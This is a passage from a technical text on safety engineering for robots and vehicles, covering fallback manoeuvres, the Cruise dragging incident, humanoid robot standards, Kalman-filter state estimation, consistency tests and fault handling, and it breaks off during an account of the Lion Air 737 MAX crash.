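| Controlled stop | Wheeled robot on flat ground | Brakes | Traffic behind runs into it; a walking robot topples |
| Hold position | Standing biped, hovering drone, arm with a load | Power, motors, an estimate of posture or position | The battery runs out; a gripper stays closed on someone's hand |
| Sit down | Biped, robot dog | Joint motors and balance, for a second or two | It crushes what is underneath; it comes too late once a fall has begun |
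| Land | Drone | Rotors, an estimate of height | It comes down on people or traffic |
| Pull over | Car in traffic | Steering, brakes, perception, usually a map | The car drives through space that may contain people |

Cutting the power is the crudest fallback, and for some machines it is the worst. A drone whose rotors stop at a height of 20 m hits the ground two seconds later at about 20 m/s. If a rigid robot 1.7 m tall with evenly distributed mass topples from standing, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s.

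Even a controlled stop is not simple for a biped. A biped walking at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground has to place a foot about 0.3 m ahead of that centre to come to rest. If a fault freezes its joints in mid-stride, it falls. A car can brake without falling, but the car behind may hit it. At 30 m/s, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and whose brakes are no better needs a gap of at least 45 m to avoid a collision.

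The fallbacks that leave a machine in the best place also depend on the most equipment. Pulling over gets a car out of traffic, but it needs nearly everything that normal driving needs, including the parts that may have just failed. One solution is to have several fallbacks and choose among them according to what still works. Cruise (2024), a filing by the driverless-taxi company to California's utilities regulator, describes such a scheme. With a moderate malfunction, a Cruise car pulled over. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. If it had lost all of that system, it stopped quickly in its lane. How the machine decides to switch to a fallback is a separate problem, which belongs with the run-time overriding of commands.

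### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise's cars also had a set of responses to collisions, and in one accident a car selected the wrong one. The filing includes an analysis that Cruise commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent used Cruise's data, but its conclusions were unfavorable to the company.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. According to Exponent, a braking command any later than that could not have prevented the second collision. The car began braking only 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s). Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would probably have hit her too.

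The car stopped less than two seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath, and its moving again was avoidable. Its software had to select either an emergency stop, which would have kept the car there, or a manoeuvre to the edge of the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. The software inferred this from the pedestrian's tracked position just before the impact, when the laser sensors detected only her raised leg. The track was wrong, so the software classified the collision as a side impact, treated it as less severe, and pulled the car over.

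The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this choice did not require it to move. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled in the car's map, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop. The car set off again and dragged the pedestrian for about 20 feet (6 m), reaching 7.7 mph. It made an immediate stop when its wheel-speed sensors showed one rear wheel turning differently from the others, which its monitoring classed as a malfunction.

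Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault that could have contributed. The functions worked as built but not well enough, as with the camera that cannot make out a person against a low sun. The collision software had the wrong location for the pedestrian, which it got from the same perception system that had just lost track of her. Recognising her as a person would not have helped, because the software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

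Pulling over after a collision is a bad default when a person may be under the car, though it is often sensible otherwise because a stationary car in a live lane can cause another accident. A safer rule would have kept the car still after any contact with something that might be a person, until the car had positive evidence that the person was clear. This rule would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump, but it would have relied only on contact detection, which worked, instead of the position estimate, which failed.

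### Standards for robots that can fall over

Conventional safety rules for industrial machines rely heavily on stopping, and safety standards have been slow to cover machines that fall when they lose power. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers gave standards much less attention than physical safety, where fault-tolerant control for falls is an active topic. BSI, the British standards body, explains how existing standards left a gap for balancing robots in factories. ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, excludes these robots. ISO 10218, on industrial robots, does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings.

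ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap. ISO, the international standards organisation, lists it as a committee draft, so its requirements can still change. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade group A3, said the industry could not agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee grouped robots by whether they fall when the power goes off. She named such falls as a new hazard for the standard to address and gave about May 2028 as the target for publication.

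The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover a humanoid that helps an elderly person at home, or a robot whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A planned second part will cover integrating these robots into particular applications.

China has moved faster, with different kinds of standards. Its first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, according to 新浪科技's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), which relays an announcement by the Chinese market regulator. Five set technical requirements in areas such as perception and decision-making, and the sixth covers platforms for testing in simulation. The announcement, as reported there, contains no numerical limits.

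The numbers come from an interview with E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion control. In Chinese standards the verb 应 ("shall") marks a requirement and 宜 ("should") a recommendation, and 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) uses them as follows:

- The computation of whole-body motion **shall** take no more than 20 ms per cycle.
- The control cycle of each joint **should** take no more than 1 ms.
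- The robot's information about its own body updates at least 200 times a second. The newspaper lists this among the requirements but uses neither verb.
- The suggested maximum speed near people is 0.5 m/s. The newspaper also calls this figure a "red line", which sounds binding, but "suggested" points to a recommendation.

Even the "shall" has limited force. RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) describes all six standards as recommended, which in the Chinese system means they are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Without such a law or contract, a manufacturer has to meet the 20 ms figure only if it wants to claim conformity.

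The three timing figures are reasonable for keeping a robot upright. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above its ankles, a lean grows by about 7 per cent in 20 ms and by less than 2 per cent between updates at 200 Hz, so the controller has time to correct it. E told the newspaper that a humanoid updating more slowly than 200 Hz can hardly move, or moves awkwardly. But a robot can meet all these minimum conditions for control and still have no safe response to a failed joint motor. The other figures in the interview mostly concern ability, such as a success rate of at least 90 per cent in grasping rigid objects.

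The first international standard for legged robots, published in 2026, sets out how to test performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles (吴, 2026, *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*). Such tests can show a buyer how well a robot walks in the conditions tested, but they do not limit the harm it does when it falls.

The 0.5 m/s speed limit comes closest to protecting bystanders directly. At that speed a 60 kg robot has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, so if it walks into someone, it is unlikely to injure them badly unless it traps them or knocks them over. But if the robot loses power and topples, its head can still come down at about 7 m/s.

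## Estimating the state with a Kalman filter

Every controller in the previous section used the exact position and speed. A real vehicle has only estimates of them, and anyone judging its safety also needs to know how wrong these may be. The Kalman filter also estimates the likely error, but this error estimate is much easier to get wrong than the position and speed estimates, because it depends on numbers an engineer chose in advance.

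### One cycle, step by step

In this section the state x consists of the gap g to the person and the speed v, and u is the braking. The filter stores an estimate x̂ of the state and a covariance matrix P. The diagonal entries of P are the variances (squared standard deviations) of the errors in g and v. The off-diagonal entry is the covariance of the two errors, which is negative if the filter tends to underestimate the gap when it overestimates the speed.

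The filter uses a linear model of the motion and of the sensor:

x(next) = F x + B u + w
y = H x + n

F advances the state by one time step Δt, and B adds the effect of the command. For the vehicle, the first line means that the gap shrinks by vΔt. Braking reduces the speed by uΔt and leaves the gap slightly larger than it would be without braking. The disturbance w is random, with mean zero and covariance Q. H converts the state into what the sensor measures. A laser measures only the gap, so H = (1 0). The sensor noise n has covariance R.

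Each cycle has five steps. A raised minus marks a prediction made before the new reading y arrives, ᵀ transposes a matrix, ⁻¹ inverts one, and I is the identity matrix.

1. Predict the state: x̂⁻ = F x̂ + B u.
2. Predict the covariance: P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q. The first term carries the old uncertainty forward, and Q adds the uncertainty from disturbances during the step.
3. Form the innovation, the reading minus the predicted reading: e = y − H x̂⁻. Its covariance is S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R.
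4. Compute the gain: K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹. For the gap, this is the predicted variance divided by the sum of the predicted and sensor variances.
5. Correct both: x̂ = x̂⁻ + K e and P = (I − K H) P⁻.

Suppose a passing forklift hides the person from the laser for one second. Just before that, the filter's estimate of the gap was exactly right at 14 m, but its speed estimate was 6.4 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The true speed is 6 m/s, the vehicle does not brake, and for simplicity Q is zero. One second later, the predicted gap is 14 − 6.4 = 7.6 m. The uncertainty in speed has given the gap a standard deviation of 0.5 m, or a variance of 0.25 m².

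The laser now reads 8.1 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m (a variance of 0.04 m²). The innovation is 0.5 m and the gain is 0.25/0.29 = 0.862, so the corrected gap is 7.6 + 0.862 × 0.5 = 8.03 m, compared with a true gap of 8 m. The variance of the corrected gap is (1 − 0.862) × 0.25 = 0.034 m², which gives a standard deviation of about 0.19 m.

The laser alone would give a standard deviation of 0.2 m, so the prediction barely improves the gap estimate. The speed estimate improves far more, although the laser does not measure speed. Overestimating the speed makes the predicted gap too small, so the two errors have a covariance of −0.25 and the gain for the speed is −0.862 per second. The filter lowers its speed estimate from 6.4 to 5.97 m/s, and the standard deviation of that estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.19 m/s.

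The covariance depends only on the model, the starting uncertainty, Q and R, because the reading y does not appear in the formulas for P⁻, K or P. If the laser had read 12 m, the estimated gap would have jumped to 11.4 m, but the calculated standard deviation would still have been 0.19 m.

### Optimality and observability

The Kalman filter is optimal, meaning that no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error, under conditions that Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025) list in *Recursive KalmanNet*. The model must be linear, and the designer must know Q and R. The disturbances and sensor errors must be Gaussian (bell-shaped), independent of each other, and independent from one moment to the next. If only the Gaussian condition fails, the filter is still the best linear estimator.

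The assumption that errors are independent over time is often the first to fail. Mortada and colleagues give the example of satellite positioning, where atmospheric conditions persist, so successive readings share much of the same error. Signal quality also differs between city and countryside.

Even when every condition holds, the filter is optimal only on average. With Gaussian errors, about one estimate in 370 is off by more than three standard deviations, which is 0.56 m here, and there is no limit on how large an error can be. The filter can therefore bound the error only with a stated probability, not with certainty.

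The sensors must also provide enough information. A system is observable if noise-free readings over some period, together with the known commands, determine the state uniquely. A linear model with n state variables is observable when n of the rows of H, HF, HF², …, HFⁿ⁻¹ are linearly independent. With the laser, the rows are (1 0) and (1 −Δt), which are independent, so two gap measurements taken at different times determine the speed. With wheel sensors alone, both rows are (0 1). The filter still runs, but no number of speed readings can determine how far away the person is.

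### Curved motion

Most robots turn, which makes the model nonlinear. A robot with heading θ moves forward by vΔt cos θ in each step, and no fixed matrix F can express that. The extended Kalman filter, which grew out of the Apollo work at Ames, predicts the state and the reading with the full nonlinear equations. To compute the covariance and the gain, it replaces F and H with the slopes of those equations at the current estimate.

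Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, describe the filter as widely used on quadrotors, legged robots and underwater vehicles. In their version, the estimate and covariance change continuously and jump whenever a reading arrives. Readings can come at any interval, so the filter can keep predicting when a robot enters a building and loses its satellite signal. For a drone with twelve state variables, the filter tracks only 90 numbers. But Vahs and colleagues point out that the Gaussian description is exact only for linear systems.

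The approximation can make the filter underestimate its error. Suppose a robot drives 8 m and its estimated heading is straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The slope of cos θ is zero at θ = 0, so the extended filter predicts exactly 8 m of forward progress and adds no uncertainty to it. But a heading error to either side shortens the forward distance. The average forward distance is 7.84 m, and the typical (root-mean-square) error of the 8 m prediction is 27 cm.

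The unscented Kalman filter avoids most of this error. It passes a small set of chosen states through the exact equations and computes the new mean and covariance from the results (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026, *Unscented KalmanNet*). For a robot with two position coordinates and a heading, it uses seven states. In this example, the seven states give a forward distance of 7.84 m with a standard deviation of 22 cm, both correct to within a centimetre.

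### Combining the robot's sensors

On most robots the inertial unit drives the prediction step, because it delivers data far more often than the other sensors. Its errors accumulate quickly. If the robot's estimated tilt is wrong by one degree, the filter treats part of gravity as a horizontal acceleration of 0.17 m/s². The resulting position error is 9 cm after one second and nearly 9 m after ten, so other sensors have to correct it.

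Wheel sensors give the vehicle's speed only while the wheels grip. If hard braking locks the wheels at 6 m/s, the sensors report zero while the vehicle is still sliding towards the person. A filter with a small R for these sensors would then estimate a speed near zero. On a legged robot, the joint angles give the body's position relative to a foot on the ground, but the filter can use them to track the body's motion over the ground only while that foot does not slip.

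A robot can use a camera to track fixed points in the scene. The filter predicts where each point should appear in the image, and the innovation is the difference between the predicted and observed positions. A single camera cannot distinguish a small scene nearby from a large one far away. Adding an inertial unit determines the scale if the robot's acceleration varies, but at constant speed the scale is unobservable and the robot needs another source of scale information, such as wheel sensors. The robot keeps moving while the computer processes an image, so the filter has to compare the image with its estimate of the robot's state at the moment of exposure.

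When several sensors observe the same object, the filter can apply steps 3 to 5 once for each sensor. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026) does this with lidar, radar and camera data from road traffic, and adds a prediction step between readings with different timestamps. Each sensor needs its own R because radar is more accurate along the line of sight than sideways, while cameras are more accurate sideways. If a neural network extracts the positions from the images, its errors need separate treatment.

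### Noise settings and false confidence

An engineer can estimate R by recording a sensor while nothing moves and calculating the variance of the readings. Q is harder to estimate because it must cover everything the motion model leaves out. Ko and Shafieezadeh note that designers usually fix both offline, although the true noise changes over time. The filter understates the uncertainty in its estimate if the values are too small and overstates it if they are too large.

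Suppose the vehicle is parked 8 m from the person and its laser takes ten readings a second, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Setting Q = 0 models the person as never moving, so the filter averages all its readings. After two seconds it reports a standard deviation of 0.2/√20, or about 0.045 m. The person then walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s. One second later the gap is 6.5 m, but the estimate is still about 7.7 m, with a reported standard deviation of under 0.04 m.

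If Q instead allows the person to move by about 0.15 m per step, the gain settles at 0.52. The estimate then trails the walking person by 0.14 m, and the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.14 m as well. But the estimate is noisier when the person stands still.

A larger Q does not help against a sensor with a constant bias. Suppose the person stays still, but the laser is mounted 0.3 m behind where the software assumes it is, so every reading is 0.3 m too long. After 20 readings, a filter with Q = 0 that ignores the bias again reports an uncertainty of about 0.045 m, but its estimate is wrong by about 0.3 m, nearly seven times as much. More data makes the mismatch worse, because after 2,000 readings the reported uncertainty has fallen to 0.0045 m while the estimate is still wrong by 0.3 m.

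The designer could add the bias to the state and let the filter estimate it, but with one laser this extended state is unobservable. A reading of 8.3 m fits an 8.3 m gap and no bias just as well as an 8 m gap and a bias of 0.3 m. The innovations look normal in both cases, so statistical tests on them would not reveal the bias, but a second sensor without the same bias would.

Increasing R, a common remedy, only delays the point at which the filter starts underestimating its error. If the designer adds the square of the bias to the sensor variance, the filter still reports an uncertainty of about 0.08 m after 20 readings, because it treats the bias as noise that averages out. It is better to include the bias as an unknown constant that contributes to P but that the filter does not estimate, as in the version Schmidt devised. If the designer gives the bias a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the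 reported uncertainty never falls below 0.3 m.

### Regions instead of probabilities

In set-based estimation, the designer specifies the largest possible disturbance and sensor error instead of their distributions, and the estimator computes a region that must contain the true state if those limits hold. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) describes the main approach, which also alternates between prediction and correction. The prediction step moves every possible state forward under every allowed disturbance, and the correction step keeps only the states that agree with the sensor reading.

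In the forklift example, suppose the speed was certainly between 5.9 and 6.9 m/s when the laser lost the person at 14 m. One second later, the gap must be between 7.1 and 8.1 m. If the laser then reads 8.1 m and its error never exceeds 0.4 m, the gap must also be between 7.7 and 8.5 m. The gap is therefore between 7.7 and 8.1 m, and the speed between 5.9 and 6.3 m/s.

This method represents the uncertainty from the biased laser more accurately, provided the designer allows for the bias. With up to 0.4 m of noise and up to 0.3 m of bias, the limit on the error is 0.7 m. The interval then always contains the true gap, and if the bias is actually 0.3 m, it never becomes narrower than 0.6 m, however many readings arrive. But if the designer forgets the bias and keeps the limit at 0.4 m, the first reading whose noise exceeds +0.1 m makes the interval exclude the true gap. The readings don't reveal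 the mistake, because they are still consistent with each other.

The regions also take a lot of computation. With a nonlinear model, the exact region usually has a shape that a computer cannot store, so the estimator encloses it in a box, an ellipsoid or a many-sided shape called a zonotope. The extra space this adds can build up from step to step. The shapes also become more complicated. In *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025), an estimator for a wheeled robot periodically replaces its starting region with a bounding box to keep the computation manageable.

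Holzinger and Althoff compared 14 methods on simulated systems. On a mildly nonlinear oscillator with two state variables, all 14 completed the 100-step run, and none needed more than 27 ms per step. When the oscillator was made strongly nonlinear, four failed. On a chain of 30 connected water tanks, only three lasted the full run, and one of those took over a second per step, too slow for readings that came every half second. Most failures happened because the regions grew until the equations no longer made sense. Holzinger and Althoff used one compromise configuration for each system, so tuning a single method could improve its results.

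A guaranteed region for the state, like any worst-case guarantee, depends on the limits chosen for the errors. A laser beam reflected by a wet surface can produce an error of several metres, and a limit wide enough to include it would make the region useless. The argument that Kalman filters are adequate for non-critical uses, while safety-critical ones need guaranteed regions, is therefore too simple.

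Set-based estimation is better when the result will be used in a worst-case proof, the errors have a physical limit, and the state has few variables. For example, a wheel sensor's error may be limited to one tooth of its gear. The Kalman filter is better when large errors are possible but rare, or when the robot has many state variables and little computing time. A vehicle can also run both, using the Kalman estimate to steer and the set-based region to check safety.

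### Learned gains and noise models

Nobody knows Q and R exactly, so researchers have trained neural networks to estimate them or to compute the gain K directly. KalmanNet, an early design of this kind, keeps the prediction and correction steps but uses a network to compute K. It produces no covariance, so it gives a safety analysis no measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

Mortada and colleagues restore the covariance. The formula for P in step 5 is correct only for the optimal gain, so they use a longer one, due to Peter Joseph, that holds for any gain:

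P = (I − K H) P⁻ (I − K H)ᵀ + K R Kᵀ

This still requires Q and R, and a second network estimates the terms that contain them. In a simulated test, the design tracked an object moving along a line, using a position sensor whose noise switched at random between two levels. At four of five noise settings, its mean squared error was roughly 20 per cent lower than that of a Kalman filter using the average noise variance, and at the fifth there was no difference. Both filters' covariances matched the actual errors well. A later paper with the same main title, *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025), tested the design with measurement noise different from that in training. The estimates remained accurate, but the learned covariances did not always match the actual errors.

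Results on real traffic are less encouraging. Mehrfard and colleagues trained a version with separate modules for each sensor. On the nuScenes driving dataset, its average position error in the forward direction was 2.13 m, about half that of a conventional tracker based on the unscented filter, although they had not tuned that tracker heavily. The median error was only 0.26 m, so a few very large errors dominated the average. If the covariances had been right, 90 per cent of the position errors would have fallen inside the expected range, but only about 60 per cent did, compared with 37 per cent for the conventional tracker. The rare large errors matter most for a vehicle with a few metres to spare, and neither estimator's covariance accounts for them.

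Ko and Shafieezadeh keep more of the original filter. One network scales each variance in the designer's Q and R to between one tenth and fifty times its original value. A second network adjusts the gain of the unscented filter by a limited amount. They report that errors in simulation were 26 to 50 per cent lower than the plain unscented filter's, and that over 11 real drone flights position error fell by 22 per cent and velocity error by 34 per cent.

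Their design guarantees that Q and R are valid covariance matrices and that the gain correction stays within its limit, but neither property bounds the estimation error. They acknowledge that the covariance P is also an approximation, because the formula does not account for how the adjusted gain depends on the current innovation.

Other work proves bounds on the estimation error. In *Stability of Jordan Recurrent Neural Network Estimator*, Kaur, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note that earlier neural estimators seem to work numerically but lack guarantees of stability and convergence. They analyse their own network for input-to-state stability, meaning that the effect of a wrong starting estimate dies away and bounded noise causes only a bounded error. This rules out unlimited drift, but the bound may be too loose to be useful to a vehicle 8 m from a person.

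*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a computable bound on the error of a state estimator. The estimator feeds sensor readings into a stable linear system, and a neural network converts that system's state into an estimate of the machine's state. Neural network verification software then certifies, over a chosen region of states, the quantities that determine the bound. The result also covers sensor noise of limited size, and the paper demonstrates it on nonlinear benchmark systems. To use the bound, a designer still has to show that the machine stays inside the certified region and that the sensor noise stays within its limit.

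## Checking that the estimate can be trusted

An engineer can check a Kalman filter's noise settings by comparing its actual errors with the errors it predicts. One standard test requires the true state, so engineers use it during development. Another uses only the innovations, which are the differences between actual and predicted measurements, so a vehicle can run it while driving.

### Two consistency tests

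The normalised estimation error squared, or NEES, is

NEES = (x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂)

With one state variable, the NEES is the squared error divided by the variance the filter reports. If the filter's assumptions hold, the NEES follows a chi-square distribution whose mean equals the number of state variables. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that engineers can compute the NEES only in simulation or with an external measuring system, because the formula contains the true state x.

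The estimate from the laser with a constant bias of 0.3 m fails this test badly. With the variance of 0.002 m² that the filter reported after 20 readings, the NEES is about 0.3²/0.002 = 45, where a correct filter would average 1. After 2,000 readings it is about 4,500. The size of the error alone would not show the problem. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) makes the same point about robots that map their surroundings while locating themselves. For these robots, the NEES is typically high when the filter has become more certain about something its sensors cannot observe.

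A single run is weak evidence, so designers average the NEES over many simulated runs. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes the usual two-sided test. With 50 runs and two state variables, the average for a correct filter lies between 1.48 and 2.59 in 95 per cent of cases. A higher average means the filter is overconfident, while a lower one means it overstates its errors, which mostly reduces performance.

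The second test uses the normalised innovation squared, or NIS:

NIS = eᵀ S⁻¹ e

The normalised innovation squared (NIS) should average the number of values the sensor measures, which is one for the laser. When the laser detected the person again behind the forklift, the innovation was 0.5 m and its variance S was 0.29 m², so the NIS was 0.5²/0.29 = 0.86. An innovation of 0.9 m would give an NIS of 2.8, and one of 1.5 m would give 7.8. With a correct filter, the NIS exceeds 6.63 on only 1 per cent of readings. Engineers call checking the NIS against such a limit gating. With a limit of 6.63, innovations of up to 1.39 m pass, so the 0.9 m innovation would pass and the 1.5 m innovation would fail.

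### What the innovations can hide

Gating finds sudden jumps. A vehicle can also find noise settings that are consistently slightly wrong by averaging the NIS over a window of recent readings, as *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) does. For 20 laser readings, a correct filter's average stays below 1.88 with 99 per cent probability. At ten readings a second, 20 readings take two seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 6 m/s covers 12 m. The average can therefore help show that a sensor needs maintenance, but it comes too late to protect a person 8 m ahead.

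A good NIS also does not prove that P is right. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) simulated a tracker that followed a drone by its radio signals. The tracker's NEES averaged 23.29 instead of 4, so its covariance was about six times too small. But its NIS was below the expected 3, which usually indicates a filter that is too cautious. Changing R could not correct both statistics, because both fall as R increases and NIS was already too low. The innovations alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about this tracker, so the in-service NIS test can't replace the NEES test, which uses ground truth.

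Gating makes the NIS harder to interpret because it removes the largest innovations. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) therefore warns against judging the accepted readings by the usual average. Suppose the true innovation variance is four times S. The average NIS over all readings is then 4, but the gate at 6.63 rejects about 20 per cent of them, and the accepted ones average only about 1.8. The designer should therefore also count the rejections, which would be only about 1 per cent of readings if S were correct.

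### After a failed test

A failed gate shows that the reading and the prediction disagree by more than S can explain, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose the laser behind the forklift reads 9.1 m when the predicted gap is 7.6 m and the true gap is 8 m. If the filter used this reading normally, its estimate would become 8.9 m, 0.9 m too long.

Rejecting the reading is the simplest response, and it works well here because the estimate stays at 7.6 m. It works badly when the prediction is wrong. The parked vehicle in the previous section has a filter with Q = 0, which has averaged 20 readings of a person standing 8 m away. Its gate now extends 0.53 m on either side of the predicted reading. The person then starts walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s. Ignoring sensor noise, the filter accepts three readings, moves its estimate to 7.96 m and rejects the fourth. Because Q = 0, its uncertainty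 never grows, so it also rejects every later reading. When the person reaches the vehicle after 5.3 seconds, the estimated distance is still 7.96 m. Without the gate, the estimate would have kept falling as the person approached.

The Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander in much this way in April 2023. When the lander passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, its measured altitude rose sharply. According to ispace (2023), the software wrongly classified the gap between the measured and estimated altitudes as a sensor fault and rejected the altitude readings from then on. *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* reports that the lander estimated its altitude as zero when it was about 5 km above the surface. ispace had included the rejection function to protect the lander from a broken altitude sensor. The company names a late change of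 landing site as a major contributing factor, because it affected the plan for testing the software.

A long run of rejections is evidence against the estimate. If the errors are independent, a correct filter rejects five readings in a row only about once in ten billion times. Either the sensor or the filter has failed, and continuing as before is wrong in both cases.

The filter can instead widen its covariance and use the reading. This helps the filter that lost the walking person recover, because a large P makes the gain close to 1 and the estimate jumps to the new reading. If the reading is wrong, however, the estimate gets worse. In the forklift example, raising the predicted variance from 0.25 to 1 m² lets the 9.1 m reading through the gate. The estimate becomes 9.04 m with a reported standard deviation of 0.2 m, although it is wrong by more than a metre. Keeping the wider covariance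 without using the reading avoids this error, but the vehicle must then allow for a much shorter gap than it probably has.

A system can switch to another sensor only if that sensor measures the same quantity and does not share the fault. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement, but identifying the faulty one requires a third sensor or a good prediction. The spare is also often less accurate, because designers usually choose the more accurate sensor as the primary one.

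The last option is to trigger the fallback. At ten readings a second, a correct filter fails the 99 per cent test about once every ten seconds, so braking at every failure would make the vehicle impractical. Requiring three failures in a row reduces the false alarms to about one in 28 hours, again if the errors are independent. The third failure comes 0.2 seconds after the first, by which time the vehicle has used 1.2 m of its 4.4 m margin. A reasonable compromise is to reject an isolated reading, let the covariance grow while no reading is accepted, and brake if the rejections continue.

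### Faults that pass

All these responses depend on the test failing, and some faults never make it fail. Suppose the parked vehicle uses the larger Q from the previous section, with a gain of 0.52, and the laser's error starts to grow by 1 cm with each reading. The filter follows the drift, and after ten seconds its estimate is wrong by about a metre. The innovations shift by only 2 cm, because the test compares each reading with a prediction that the earlier faulty readings have already shifted. They normally scatter by about 29 cm, so neither the gate nor a short average will reveal the drift.

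Comparing two sensors reveals drift in one, but not a fault they share, such as low sun that blinds two cameras at once.

Deliberate deception is worse, because the tests are designed for errors that arise by chance. Someone who can influence a sensor, for example by transmitting false satellite signals, can keep the readings plausible while gradually moving them away from the truth, so that the innovations look as harmless as those of a slow drift. An attacker may also be able to affect several sensors together, which random failures rarely do.

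A robot can put off deciding which sensors are faulty until it has to. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) allows faulty sensors to report any value. The designer lists the possible fault patterns, each a set of sensors that might fail or be attacked together. For every pattern, the robot runs an extended Kalman filter that ignores those sensors. Whichever of these patterns occurs, one of the filters has used only healthy sensors, but the robot does not know which one.

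The robot then looks for a command that is safe under every estimate. It judges safety with a control barrier function, represented here by a neural network. The function is positive inside the safe set, and a command is allowed only if it keeps the function from decreasing faster than a permitted rate.

A large fault can pull the estimates so far apart that no command satisfies them all. To isolate the fault, the robot runs another filter for each pair of patterns, which ignores the sensors suspected in either one. When two estimates conflict, the robot drops the one that is too far from the estimate of the pair's shared filter. Ten patterns require 55 filters in total, which is feasible for a small model.

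Zhang and colleagues prove that the robot stays in the safe set with at least a chosen probability, whichever of the listed patterns occurs. They report that their method met the safety constraint in two case studies, a mobile robot avoiding obstacles and a spacecraft rendezvous, and that an existing neural barrier function failed in both.

The proof requires a complete list of patterns, so if glare can blind all the cameras, one pattern must contain all of them. The sensors left after removing any two patterns must still be enough to track the state. A vehicle with one laser and wheel sensors does not meet this condition, because without the laser it cannot determine the gap. With three sensors that each measure the gap, it could tolerate a fault in any one. The designer also needs an error bound for each filter, but the theorem that Zhang and colleagues rely on shows that a bound exists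 without giving its size.

### Protection levels

Aviation has a more developed way of bounding undetected position errors. A satellite navigation receiver computes a protection level, a bound on its position error. For the common kinds of satellite-guided landing approach, the probability that the true error exceeds this bound without a warning must stay below about 2 in 10 million per approach. Each procedure has an alert limit, the largest error it can tolerate. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the crew has to stop relying on the position, even though it may be accurate.

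The calculation has to cover both ordinary noise and undetected faults. In the forklift example, the corrected gap had a standard deviation of 0.19 m. If the errors were Gaussian, they would exceed 5.33 standard deviations, or about 1 m, once in 10 million times. But if the prediction is exactly right and the laser reading is wrong by 1.3 m, the reading still passes the gate and shifts the estimate by 1.1 m. The protection level therefore has to be larger than 1 m, and how much larger depends on how often such faults occur and how many of them the gate misses.

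Satellite navigation is well suited to this calculation because its operators publish fault rates and a receiver usually has signals from more satellites than it needs. The receiver can leave out one satellite at a time and compare the resulting positions, much as Zhang and colleagues leave out sets of sensors.

Engineers have applied only part of the method to robots. Some satellite receivers for cars and drones report a protection level, and researchers have derived similar bounds for robots that locate themselves by laser-scanned landmarks. These robots can mistake one landmark for another, a fault that hardly arises with satellites because each signal carries an identifying code. Cameras and lasers also lack agreed fault rates like those used in aviation, and without such rates a probability of 1 in 10 million is mostly a guess. The bounds usually cover the robot's own position on a map,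 but not its distance to a person who isn't on the map. Finally, aviation allows six to ten seconds for the warning on these approaches, whereas the vehicle in the example must start braking within 0.73 seconds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed because a feedback function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), acted on one faulty sensor without comparing it with another. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

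Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21° higher than the right one throughout the flight. The left sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The pilots could stop it with their electric trim switches, but this also reset it, and it could act again five seconds later. The captain countered it about twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to offset it. The force on the control column rose above 100 pounds, exceeding the regulatory limit of 75.

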